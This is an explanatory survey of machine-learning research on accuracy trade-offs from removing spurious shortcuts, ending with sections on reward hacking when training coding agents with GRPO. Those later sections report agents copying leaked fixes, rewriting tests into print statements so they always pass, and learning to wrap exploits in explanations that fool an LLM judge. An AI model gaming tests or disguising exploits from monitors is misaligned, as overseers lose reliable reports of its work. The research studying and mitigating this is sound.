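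### Keeping the accuracy with unlabelled data

Robust self-training avoids the loss of accuracy in this setting. Developers train a first model, which uses s, on the labelled data. They use it to predict labels for a large number of unlabelled examples, then train a second model, without s, on the real and predicted labels together. In the regression, the second model learns from the unlabelled data how s depends on the core features, so it makes the same predictions as the first without s as an input. In the example with two core features, its weights are 2 and α.

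In the linear theory, the second model also copies the first one's mistakes, so if α is −2 it copies a bad estimate. The method could not recover the 15 points in the bird example either, because shape does not determine the background and the lost information is nowhere else in the input.

Khani and Liang tested this on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. They trained a small neural network to predict whether a person was wearing lipstick. The spurious feature was a separate input indicating whether the person wore earrings, so removing it left the photograph unchanged. They used 1,000 labelled and 50,000 unlabelled examples and averaged the results over 50 runs.

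| Group | Share of people | With earrings input | Without | Without, self-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% | 83.2% |
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% | 83.4% |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% | 58.7% |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% | 84.8% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% | 85.2% |

Removing the earrings input lowered accuracy by 1 point on average, but raised it by 26 points for people who wore only earrings and lowered it by 11 for people who wore both. Self-training recovered most of the average loss. It also kept most of the groups' gains, although in theory the self-trained model should have made the same predictions as the model with the earrings input. When the experimenters set that input to its worst value for each photograph, the accuracy of the model using it fell to 66.7%.

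The experiments also gave some evidence for the shift to a second shortcut. A model that also took hair colour as an input scored 37.0% on the earrings-only group, and removing hair colour lowered this to 33.3%.

The other experiment used Wikipedia comments that human raters had marked as toxic or not. The spurious features were 17 identity terms, such as "gay" and "Chinese", which the experimenters replaced with a neutral token. Accuracy fell from 90.1% to 89.0%. Among comments containing "gay", it fell by 40 points on toxic ones and rose by 19 on non-toxic ones. Self-training raised overall accuracy only to 89.6%. Khani and Liang attribute part of the remaining loss to the labels. Some comments are toxic only because of the group they mention, and some raters had marked harmless statements as toxic, such as one saying that a user is gay. In the first case, the identity term carries real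 information about toxicity. In the second, the model lost accuracy because its predictions no longer matched prejudiced labels in the test set, which a developer should welcome.

Losses of about a point are small compared with the 15-point loss in the bird example, and they come from models trained on very few labelled examples. In a third experiment, on pairs of handwritten digits, the gap shrank as the training set grew. More data can fix this kind of loss, but it can't supply information that the core features lack.

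### Accuracy against robustness to small perturbations

A related dispute concerns features too faint for people to notice. Attackers can often make an image classifier fail by changing every pixel slightly. Adversarial training counters this by training on the worst such change to each image. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) reports results on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Adversarial training raised one network's accuracy under attack from 0% to 41.9% but lowered its accuracy on unaltered images from 92.2% to 79.6%.

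They prove that for some data such a loss is unavoidable. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature, x₁, equals y with probability p, say 95%. There are also d weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small. Each weak feature is nearly useless alone, but their average is right more than 99% of the time if η is at least 3/√d. An attacker may shift every feature by up to ε, and ε is at least 2η. That is enough to move the mean of each weak feature from ηy to −ηy, so that the weak features look exactly as they would for the opposite label. The theorem states that any classifier with accuracy of at least 1 − δ on unaltered data has accuracy of at most

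δp/(1 − p)

under attack. With p = 95%, a classifier that is 99% accurate can get at most 19% under attack.

To reach 99% accuracy, the classifier can fail on at most a fifth of the 5% of cases where x₁ is wrong, so in most of those cases it must follow the weak features instead. The attack makes the other 95% of cases look just like these, with x₁ and the weak features in conflict, but now x₁ is right. The classifier therefore gets at most a fifth of the 95% right, which is 19% of all cases. If it reaches that limit, it is wrong on all of the other 5%. A classifier that uses only x₁ gets 95% with or without the attack, but it gives up the few points of accuracy that the weak features would have added.

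The theorem covers every classifier and holds even with unlimited data, but it needs p below 1 and an attack of at least 2η. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argue that photographs differ from the theorem's data, in which the classes overlap. In four image collections, apart from a few duplicates and noisy images, they found that the distance between images from different classes was at least three times the usual size of an attack. With classes that well separated, a classifier that is both accurate and robust must exist. They conclude that the trade-off is not intrinsic, although adversarial training still lowered their own network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 93.8% to 83.5%.

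Even when such a classifier exists, training may not find it. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves that for any size of training set, there are problems where a perfectly robust classifier exists and learning an accurate one is easy, but learning one that is both from that many examples is impossible. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) also attribute the tradeoff to limited data, using the same minimum-norm argument as Khani and Liang. Adversarial training lowered their CIFAR-10 accuracy from 95.2% to 87.3%, and self-training on 500,000 unlabelled images raised it to 91.8%. An ordinary classifier with the same extra images reached 96.4%, so a gap of 4.6 points remained. They found that adversarial training reduced accuracy by less as the labelled data grew. Tsipras and colleagues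 had seen the opposite, most clearly on handwritten digits, where adversarial training improved accuracy with few examples and reduced it with many.

Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, prove that a flexible enough classifier draws a boundary between two classes that stays within a distance of order √ε of the best one, or of order ε if the best boundary is smooth. They describe the 2018 theorem as a result about linear classifiers, but its proof is not limited to them. The two results are compatible because the new bound applies to small attacks on a fixed distribution and measures the distance between boundaries rather than the share of correct answers.

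Part of the shortfall in accuracy under attack may come from flaws in the test. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) predicts that accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90% however large the models become. People also scored about 90% in a small study, because some attacks had changed the image so much that its original label no longer fitted.

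In practice, adversarially trained models are still less accurate than ordinary models on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models with ordinary models of the same or a similar design. The average loss in accuracy on unaltered images ranged from 3.5 to 17.5 points across four benchmarks. The most robust CIFAR-10 model scored 93.6% on unaltered images and 75.3% under attack, while the best ordinary model scored 99.5% on unaltered images.

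## Classifiers on shifted data and on their worst-served groups

Real classifiers trained to ignore backgrounds, gender or telltale words often show the same trade-off as in the bird example. Most well-known experiments date from 2018 to 2024 and used networks that are small by today's standards, mainly ResNet-50 for images and BERT for text. Their scores are dated, but 2025 work on the same data still finds similar trade-offs.

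### Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI

Sagawa and colleagues named their dataset of cut-out birds Waterbirds. In the training set, 95% of the birds of each kind appear on their usual background. Of the 4,795 training pictures, 184 show landbirds on water and 56 show waterbirds on land. On data with this mix, a classifier could get every waterbird on land wrong and lose only 1.2 points of average accuracy.

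In the test set, by contrast, half of each kind of bird appears on each background, so there are enough of the rare combinations to measure accuracy on them. Sagawa and colleagues estimate accuracy on data that matches the training set by measuring accuracy on each of the four groups separately and weighting the results by the groups' shares of the training set.

In CelebA, the set of celebrity photographs that Khani and Liang also used, the model has to tell blond hair from dark hair. The spurious feature is gender, and its correlation with hair color was already in the photographs. Blond men make up 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs. A third dataset, MultiNLI, contains pairs of sentences, and the model has to decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" are common in the contradictory pairs, so the smallest group consists of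 pairs where the second sentence contains such a word but follows from the first.

### Four ways to train

Write L_g(θ) for the model's average loss on group g, p_g for the group's share of the training data, and m for the number of groups. Three of the methods differ only in how they combine the groups:

- ordinary training minimises Σ p_g L_g(θ);
- reweighting minimises (1/m) Σ L_g(θ);
- group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the largest L_g(θ).

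Reweighting usually means sampling from each group equally often, which makes each waterbird on land count about 21 times as much as before. Group DRO instead keeps raising the weight of groups with a high loss throughout training, so training concentrates on whichever group the model is currently worst at.

Group DRO does little for a network that can memorise its training data. With standard settings, ordinary training produced a network that classified every group of Waterbirds training images correctly, but only 60.0% of the worst group's test images. Group DRO had almost no training errors left to correct, and on CelebA its worst-group accuracy was 41.1%, the same as with ordinary training. It helped much more when Sagawa and colleagues prevented memorisation, either by strongly penalising large weights or by stopping training early. With the penalty, group DRO reached worst-group accuracy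 of 86.7% on CelebA and 84.6% on Waterbirds. Under ordinary training, the same penalty reduced worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 21.3%, presumably because the network could no longer memorise the exceptions.

The fourth method retrains only the classifier's final layer, which weighs the features that the rest of the network extracts. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) train the whole network in the ordinary way, discard the final layer, and fit a new one on a small set of held-out examples with equal numbers from each group.

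Retraining the last layer works if the network has learned to recognise birds but gives too much weight to the background. To check this, they trained a network on pictures in which the background always matched the bird. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on the normal test pictures and 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. A network trained only on grey backgrounds scored 95.5%, so the shortcut had barely interfered with learning about birds. It can interfere more when the intended feature is much harder to learn than the shortcut and the two always agree in training. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) reports that, on medical data, the method could help the worst group but the classifier remained susceptible to spurious correlations.

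Each cell below gives average accuracy first and worst-group accuracy second, in per cent.

| Method | Study | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Sagawa and colleagues, 2019 | 97.0 / 63.7 | 94.9 / 47.8 | 82.8 / 66.4 |
| Reweighting | same | 95.1 / 88.0 | 92.9 / 83.3 | 81.2 / 64.8 |
| Group DRO | same | 93.5 / 91.4 | 92.9 / 88.9 | 81.4 / 77.7 |
| Ordinary | Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022 | 98.1 / 74.9 | 95.3 / 46.9 | 82.8 / 65.9 |
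| Last layer retrained | same | 94.2 / 92.9 | 91.3 / 88.3 | 82.1 / 74.7 |

Group DRO lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points and raised worst-group accuracy by 11 to 41 points. Last-layer retraining had a similar effect. On MultiNLI, reweighting lowered both accuracies. Sagawa and colleagues suspect that it gave the rare group too much weight and the others too little.

How much average accuracy falls also depends on the baseline. Group DRO had higher average accuracy on Waterbirds than ordinary training when both used the strong penalty (96.6% compared with 95.7%). An adjustment that favours small groups then raised group DRO's worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered its average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

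### A 2025 method and two kinds of average

*Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduces SCER, a method that works directly on the network's internal features. SCER computes the average features of each group. The difference between the averages for waterbirds on land and waterbirds on water shows how the network represents the background, and the difference between the averages for waterbirds and landbirds on the same background shows how it represents the bird. SCER penalizes the final layer for relying on the background direction and rewards it for relying on the bird direction.

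| Dataset | Ordinary: average / worst | SCER: average / worst |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 84.1 / 69.1 | 92.1 / 91.2 |
| CelebA | 95.1 / 62.6 | 92.7 / 91.4 |
| MetaShift | 91.3 / 82.6 | 91.6 / 86.7 |
| MultiNLI | 80.9 / 66.8 | 80.4 / 76.8 |
| CivilComments | 85.4 / 63.7 | 81.7 / 74.0 |

On CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments (online comments marked as toxic or not), average accuracy falls while worst-group accuracy rises. On Waterbirds the average rises by 8 points, although every method in the earlier table lowered it, probably because the two averages use different mixes of groups. An ordinary classifier scores about 97% on the training mix, so the 84.1% reported here is probably its accuracy on the balanced test set, where half the birds are on the wrong background. As in the break-even example, removing the shortcut raises or lowers average accuracy depending on how often the background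 is misleading. Anyone comparing averages across papers has to check which mix of groups each one uses.

SCER has the highest worst-group accuracy in Park and colleagues' comparison, but they list group DRO at only 78.6% on Waterbirds, a figure from an earlier benchmark study. Sagawa and colleagues reported 91.4% for the same method in 2019. By the figures in the original papers, SCER is 2.5 points ahead of group DRO on CelebA, level on Waterbirds and slightly behind on MultiNLI. Differences in tuning make these comparisons rough, but worst-group accuracy on these datasets appears to have improved little in six years.

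SCER's advantage is clearer when the training data contain almost none of the rare cases. Park and colleagues also tested it on handwritten digits coloured so that the colour predicts the label. When this correlation was 99%, worst-group accuracy was 8.5% with ordinary training, 38.7% with group DRO and 56.0% with SCER. They then removed one group from the training data entirely. In that test, PDE, which starts from balanced data and gradually adds the rest, had the highest average accuracy (71.0%) but the lowest worst-group accuracy (8.3%). SCER had an average accuracy of 65.3% and a worst-group accuracy of 59.6%.

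These methods need to know what the shortcut is, usually through a group label on each training or validation example. The labels don't have to be perfect. Sagawa and colleagues replaced the gender label on CelebA with a lipstick label and added four irrelevant attributes, which made 64 groups. Group DRO still reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the original four groups, compared with 86.7% with the right labels and 37.8% for ordinary training. *Invariance Pair Guidance* (Surner, Khelil and Bothmann, 2025) instead uses pairs of examples, such as the same bird on two backgrounds, and corrects the model during training when its answers to a pair differ. The pairs can make up less than 3% of the training data, but someone still has to know that the background shouldn't matter.

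### Textures and shapes

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, studied a shortcut in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They made pictures in which shape and texture disagree, such as a cat with elephant skin. When people's answers matched either the shape or the texture, they matched the shape 96% of the time. The figure for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet was 22%.

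Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting to make texture useless for recognising objects. They then trained the same network in different ways. Kirichenko and colleagues later retested the resulting models, and the table gives their figures. Shape bias is the share of decisions that follow shape when shape and texture conflict. ImageNet-R contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions, and ImageNet-C contains distorted photographs.

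| Training images | ImageNet | Shape bias | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.0% | 21.4% | 23.8% | 39.8% |
| Repainted | 60.3% | 81.4% | 26.9% | 38.1% |
| Both | 74.6% | 34.7% | 27.6% | 45.7% |
| Both, then ordinary | 76.8% | 20.5% | 25.6% | 42.3% |

Training on repainted images alone lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs, where texture is informative, by almost 16 points. Training on both kinds and then fine-tuning on ordinary images raised it by just under a point. Geirhos and colleagues presented the fine-tuned model as evidence that learning about shape improves accuracy. That model also scored higher on a separate test of locating objects, at 75.1 compared with 70.7.

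In the new measurements, the model with the highest accuracy on ImageNet classified images by shape no more often than the model that had never seen a repainted image. Kirichenko and colleagues think that it learned better shape features but that its last layer still gave more weight to texture. Its gain on ImageNet is therefore evidence that the network learned something useful from the repainted images, but not that removing a shortcut raises accuracy on matching data. The model trained on both kinds of image without the final step is a better example of a favourable trade, since it lost 1.4 points on ImageNet and gained about 4 and 6 points on the two shifted sets.

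### Sentences that share their words

Models trained on MultiNLI also learn that a sentence usually follows from another if it uses the same words. The HANS test contains pairs for which this fails. "The judge thanked the lawyer" does not follow from "The judge was thanked by the lawyer", even though the second sentence contains every word of the first. *Mind the Trade-off* (Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych, 2020) compared ways of training BERT not to rely on such cues.

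The methods all start with a deliberately weak model that is given only the cue, such as the proportion of shared words. In the older product-of-experts method, training multiplies the main model's probabilities by the weak model's. If the weak model already gets an example right, that example contributes little to the main model's training. This raised accuracy on HANS from 61.1% to 69.2% but lowered it by 1.6 points on the MultiNLI test.

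When Utama and colleagues added the weak model's predictions back at test time, the main model recovered its accuracy on MultiNLI, which had fallen by 1.6 points, but lost its gain on HANS. Improving on HANS did not require that fall, though, since their own method, confidence regularisation, reached 69.1% on HANS with no loss on MultiNLI.

Confidence regularisation keeps every example in play and makes the model less sure of the easy ones. An ordinary model first assigns a probability p_k to each answer k. If β is the probability that the weak model gives to the right answer, the method replaces each p_k with

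p_k^(1−β) / Σ_j p_j^(1−β),

and trains a fresh copy of the model on the results. When β is 0 nothing changes, and as β approaches 1 all the answers become equally likely. For example, if the ordinary model gives the three answers 90%, 5% and 5%, and β is 0.8, the new targets are about 47%, 26% and 26%. The model still learns which answer is right, but has less reason to become confident because of shared words. On a fact-checking dataset, the method raised accuracy on matching data from 85.8% to 86.4% and on one shifted set from 57.9% to 60.5%.

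It did not avoid the trade-off everywhere. The task in the Quora Question Pairs dataset is to decide whether two questions are duplicates. PAWS is a shifted test for this task, made of question pairs that share most of their words but usually differ in meaning.

| Method | Quora: duplicates | Quora: others | PAWS: duplicates | PAWS: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.4% | 92.5% | 96.9% | 9.8% |
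| Product of experts | 80.8% | 93.5% | 71.0% | 49.9% |
| Confidence regularisation | 85.0% | 91.5% | 91.0% | 19.8% |

Word overlap alone is enough to classify almost 80% of the Quora training examples correctly, which leaves few examples from which a model could learn anything better. The product-of-experts model gained 40 points on non-duplicates in PAWS but lost 26 on duplicates. On Quora it also did slightly better on non-duplicates and much worse on duplicates. Part of the apparent progress may just come from the model answering "not a duplicate" more often.

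### Chest X-rays at another hospital

For *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024), Yang, Zhang and colleagues trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston, varying the diagnosis, the training method and the demographic attribute they tried to protect. They then tested the models on X-rays from California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam.

They measured overall performance by AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. They measured fairness by comparing how often the model missed disease in different groups. The rate at which ordinary models missed an enlarged heart differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. These gaps tended to be larger in models whose internal features revealed more about a patient's age, race or sex.

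On the Boston data, methods such as group DRO closed these gaps at a similar AUROC but did worse on other measures. In recognising healthy X-rays, for instance, fairer models differed more between groups in how well their predicted probabilities matched the actual frequencies.

The improvement in fairness often did not carry over to other hospitals. Models with a high AUROC in Boston generally had a high AUROC elsewhere, but in 5 of 16 combinations of diagnosis and attribute, models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. In three more, fairness in Boston had only a weak positive correlation with fairness elsewhere. One model trained in California treated men and women almost equally there, but on the Boston data it wrongly classified sick patients as healthy more often, by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men.

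Yang and colleagues then asked how a developer with data from only one hospital should choose a model. They discarded models with poor overall performance and compared eight selection rules across 42 settings. Choosing the model whose features revealed the least about demographics led to smaller fairness gaps at other hospitals, on average, than choosing the model with the smallest gap at the original hospital. This supports removing the shortcut itself, not just its visible effect on one hospital's data. They add that the rule would be wrong where a demographic attribute affects the disease, as sex does for breast cancer.

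The problem persists in larger models. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports that a leading chest X-ray model had larger gaps between groups than board-certified radiologists across five public datasets. The model also encoded much more demographic information than the radiologists could infer.

### When matching accuracy predicts shifted accuracy

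If better models were always better everywhere, developers could ignore most of this and test on matching data. For many kinds of shift that is nearly true. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models and plotted each one's accuracy on matching data against its accuracy on shifted data. After a standard rescaling of both axes, the points fell close to a straight line:

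Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) ≈ a · Φ⁻¹(matching accuracy) + b,

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve, and a and b depend on the pair of datasets. Matching accuracy explained 99.7% of the variation between models on CIFAR-10.2, a new version of the CIFAR-10 photographs, and 98.4% on satellite images from later years. Models usually scored lower on the shifted data, but in almost the same order. More training data, longer training and different settings moved a model along the line and not off it.

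The pattern did not hold for tissue samples from a new hospital. Among models that were 95% accurate at the original hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50% to 95%, where 50% is no better than guessing. The hospitals stained and photographed their samples differently.

Accuracy on the original data and accuracy on shifted data can also be negatively correlated. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data together with irrelevant features can be enough to cause this, and that shortcuts can have the same effect. Waterbirds is an example if worst-group accuracy replaces accuracy on shifted data. In Sagawa and colleagues' results, ordinary training has the highest average accuracy and the lowest worst-group accuracy, group DRO has the lowest average and the highest worst-group accuracy, and reweighting is in between on both.

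Both patterns make sense if models differ in how well they extract information from images, which helps on any data, and in how heavily they rely on a shortcut, which helps only where the shortcut works. Models that differ mainly in general ability will follow a rising line, while models that differ mainly in their reliance on a misleading background will follow a falling one.

This also limits what many shifted tests can show about shortcuts. The collection process for CIFAR-10.2 closely repeated the original one, so backgrounds and textures that predicted the label in the old photographs probably predict it in the new ones. A shifted test that ranks models almost exactly as the matching test does adds little information about which of them use a shortcut. The balanced birds and HANS are more informative because each breaks a particular correlation.

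### Gaming the shifted test

A test that breaks a known correlation is vulnerable in another way. In visual question answering, a model answers questions about a picture, but it can often guess the answer from the question alone. For example, the answer to most questions that begin "Is there a" is "yes". The VQA-CP benchmark sorts questions into 65 types by their opening words and gives each type different common answers in training and testing, so that guesses learned in training fail.

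Teney and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, found that the new arrangement had created a new shortcut. Answers that were common in training were rare in the test, and vice versa, so a method could score well by preferring answers that had been rare in training. To demonstrate this, they built deliberately impractical models. One picked answers at random, favouring those that had been rare in training for that type of question. Another computed its best answer and then gave a different one. Such simple methods, including random guessing, beat the best published results on some types of question.

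Most published methods did not exploit the reversal so openly, but their developers often did so indirectly. VQA-CP has no official validation set, and almost all developers used the test set to choose settings and decide when to stop training. This favours the settings that best fit the reversed answers. The usual check on matching data did not reveal the problem, because researchers retrained their models on a more balanced dataset before measuring accuracy there. The matching and shifted accuracies they reported therefore came from different models. When Teney and colleagues took the models trained on VQA-CP and tested them on matching data, accuracy dropped significantly.

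The choice of validation data matters just as much without any gaming. Sagawa and colleagues trained group DRO on CelebA in three ways:

| Setting | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.7% | 41.1% |
| Strong penalty | 93.5% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | 91.8% | 88.3% |

A developer who chose between these models by average accuracy would take the standard one. Choosing by worst-group accuracy would favor the group DRO model, which is 2.9 points less accurate on average but 47 points more accurate on the worst group.

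Selecting for the worst group requires enough validation examples of the rare groups, so developers have to collect them deliberately. Sagawa and colleagues gave Waterbirds a balanced validation set, and they warn that a typical one, split at random from the training collection, would make tuning noisier. With the usual mix, a validation set of about 1,200 pictures would contain around 14 waterbirds on land, and one extra mistake would lower that group's accuracy by about 7 points. Kirichenko and colleagues argue that developers who have such data should use it for training, as last-layer retraining does, as well as for choosing settings.

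## How exploits during training displace the intended skill

A bird classifier can use both the bird and the background in the same answer, whereas a coding agent more often does one thing or the other on each attempt, either working out a repair or copying one. Reinforcement learning makes whatever earned the reward more likely next time, so an agent that passes the tests mostly by copying will mostly learn to copy. How much this reduces what it learns about debugging depends partly on how the training method uses test results to update the model.

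### Scoring each attempt against its group

A common method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model attempts the same task n times, and the grader gives attempt i a reward rᵢ. Each attempt then gets an advantage, which *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) writes as

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / s,

where r̄ is the group's mean reward and s is its standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. Training makes the steps in an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, and a larger advantage has a larger effect.

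If a pass earns 1, a failure earns 0 and k of the n attempts pass, the formula gives √((n − k)/k) for a pass and −√(k/(n − k)) for a failure. A pass therefore counts for more when passes are rare.

Suppose an agent attempts a bug fix 16 times. It passes 12 times by copying the published fix, repairs the bug itself once, and fails three times.

| Attempts | Number | Advantage if exploits earn 1 | Advantage if exploits earn 0 |
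|---|---|---|---|
| Honest pass | 1 | +0.48 | +3.87 |
| Exploited passes | 12 | +0.48 | −0.26 |
| Failures | 3 | −2.08 | −0.26 |

When exploits earn the full reward, the honest pass has the same advantage as each of the 12 exploits, so training reinforces copying 12 times as much as debugging. It also strongly discourages the three failures. If the agent was trying to debug in all three, its four honest attempts have an average advantage of −1.44, and training steers it away from debugging even though debugging had just worked on that task. Scoring the exploits at zero raises that average to +0.77. *STAR-GRPO* (2026) calls this problem a structural weakness of group-relative training, because an undeserved reward shifts the baseline for every other attempt in the group.

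If the agent had also copied the fix in the three failed attempts, all 16 would have passed and every advantage would have been zero. The agent would then have learned nothing from the task, not even from its honest pass. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) explains that the update depends on how much rewards vary within a group. A group whose attempts all receive the same reward therefore contributes nothing to the update, however many of those attempts were wrong.

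Some developers leave out the division by s. The honest pass then has an advantage of 0.19 when exploits are rewarded and 0.94 when they are scored at zero, so the correction multiplies the advantage by 5 instead of 8.

Xiaomi, which also used 16 attempts per task to train its MiMo-V2.6 models, makes this correction during training. According to *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a grading model compares the attempts in a group, and any attempt that it confirms relied on a leaked answer gets a reward of zero before the system recalculates the advantages. Confirmed exploits stayed below 2% of attempts throughout training. The correction was not the only reason, because the team had also used an agent to search the training environments for exploits and had closed the routes it found until it could find no more. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes similar leaks in another project, where models also copied finished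 code from build folders.

Scoring exploits at zero doesn't help if every pass in the group was an exploit, because every attempt then scores zero. A negative reward would still discourage the exploits if some attempts in the group were not exploits. But in the example above, a reward of −1 for each exploit gives the honest pass an advantage of 2.89 and each failure an advantage of 1.18, so training would also reinforce the failures.

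### The Qwen team's monitor

Besides deleting later commits, the Qwen team had cut off the network for training tasks that didn't need it. *The Verification Horizon* reports that Qwen-Turbo, one of the team's language models, passed 60.0% of its attempts in these environments. It passed slightly less often when it searched the project's history (56.6%) and much less often when it tampered with the test harness (41.5%). But in 4.3% of attempts, the model still retrieved the fix itself, for instance by downloading the original pull request, and 72.3% of those attempts passed. Training would therefore still favour this exploit, even though most of the others no longer seemed to improve the model's chance of passing.

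The Qwen team's monitor reads the full record of each attempt, including the commands, network connections, files opened and final patch. It checks the record against a list of patterns, each specifying the evidence to look for, the leak that evidence would indicate and how to respond. After each stretch of training, a reviewing agent searches recent attempts for new exploits, concentrating on attempts that passed or that the monitor flagged. The team adds any recurring exploit to the list before training continues.

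When an attempt matches a high-risk pattern, the team penalizes individual tokens, the short pieces of text that a model writes one at a time. *Unifying Group-Relative and Self-Distillation Policy Optimization via Sample Routing* (2026) points out that standard GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, so it cannot single out the ones responsible for the outcome. For example, an agent might read the bug report carefully, write a useful test and then download the fix. Penalizing the whole attempt would discourage the reading and the test too, but a token-level penalty can target just the download.

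On three benchmarks, the team compared Qwen-Turbo trained with and without the monitor. In the table below, the first figure in each cell is for the model trained without the monitor. Each headline score is the sum of the clean score and the exploited passes.

| Benchmark | Clean score | Exploited passes | Headline score | Exploit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 36.5% → 65.0% | 41.4% → 0.7% | 77.8% → 65.7% | 51.5% → 2.1% |
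| SWE-bench Multilingual | 50.7% → 66.3% | 23.8% → 0.8% | 74.5% → 67.2% | 31.2% → 1.6% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 33.4% → 50.3% | 20.6% → 0.1% | 54.0% → 50.4% | 30.6% → 0.2% |
| Average | 40.2% → 60.5% | 28.6% → 0.6% | 68.8% → 61.1% | 37.8% → 1.3% |

On average, the headline score fell by almost 8 points and the clean score rose by 20. On all three benchmarks, a developer who chose by headline score would release the model trained without the monitor.

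### How much of the gain is skill

A model that merely stopped copying would get a higher clean score, because it could have solved some of the copied tasks by itself. The 20 points therefore may not all be debugging skill that exploits had kept the baseline from learning.

A sealed rerun of both models would separate the two explanations, but the Qwen team did not report one for the baseline. Recovery rates from other models can at least illustrate how much the answer might matter. If Qwen-Turbo's rate were 68%, like that of the frontier model in Dan and colleagues' count, the baseline's honest score would be

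40.2 + 0.68 × 28.6 ≈ 59.5%,

allowing for rounding, and the monitor would have added only 1 point.

| Assumed recovery rate | Source of the rate | Baseline's honest score | Gain from the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | None: clean score taken at face value | 40.2% | +20.3 |
| 20% | Qwen3-Coder Next | 45.9% | +14.6 |
| 68% | Frontier model tested by Dan and colleagues | 59.5% | +1.0 |
| 74% | Opus 4.8 Max | 61.4% | −0.8 |

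None of these rates comes from the model in question. Its closest relative is Qwen3-Coder Next. At that model's rate, most of the gain would remain, but the rate is a rough estimate and probably too low. The gain would disappear at a rate of about 71%, or 82% on SWE-Bench Pro, so the case for a real gain is strongest on SWE-Bench Pro.

On SWE-bench Verified, the baseline passed 75% of the attempts in which the monitor flagged nothing, compared with 66% for the model trained with the monitor. On SWE-Bench Pro, the figures were 48% and 50%. If the baseline copied mainly when it couldn't solve a task, its unflagged attempts were on easier tasks, and the comparison favors it. Still, the baseline's results don't look like those of a model that had lost the ability to repair software.

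The Qwen team also published training curves. Without the monitor, the headline score could keep rising while exploits accounted for a growing share of the passes, and the clean score dropped sharply late in training. With the monitor, the clean score did not collapse. The curves show that the baseline copied more as training went on and that the monitor prevented this increase. They don't show that the baseline lost any skill, because the clean score would also fall if the model began copying repairs it could still have written.

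The monitor used to train the model was also used to judge which passes were clean, and this could inflate the result. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on programming problems where it could overwrite the function that ran the tests. They penalised it whenever a larger language model acting as judge flagged an exploit. The model learned to surround its exploits with explanations and printed test results. In the three runs they examined, the judge's accuracy fell by 43%. The accuracy of three other judges not used in training fell by between 30% and 34%, so switching to a new monitor at the end may not be enough.

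Qwen-Turbo's exploits are probably harder to disguise, because a download leaves a command in the log regardless of what else the model writes. The regular updates to the pattern list should also help. But an exploit that the list doesn't cover would still count as a clean pass, and training rewards the model for finding one.

### Testing with the exploit disabled

Experiments on smaller models avoid both problems by measuring skill where the exploit cannot work. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, trained Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B with GRPO on medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a collection of programming exercises. Code that compiled earned a reward of 0.5, and code that passed all the tests earned another 3. The models could rewrite the tests, but no prompt told them to.

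Training went through three phases. In roughly the first 10 steps, the models often rewrote the tests but gained little, because their new tests included checks that their own solutions failed. They then turned to solving the problems but mostly failed. From about step 25, they went back to rewriting the tests and replaced the checks with print statements, so the tests always passed. Wu and Tang saw this return to rewriting tests in both models across five random seeds.

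The GRPO formula helps explain why the second attempt at exploiting took over. In a group with 15 failures, a lone exploited pass has an advantage of 3.87, the same as a lone honest pass. GRPO therefore very strongly reinforces a model's first successful exploits on problems it can rarely solve.

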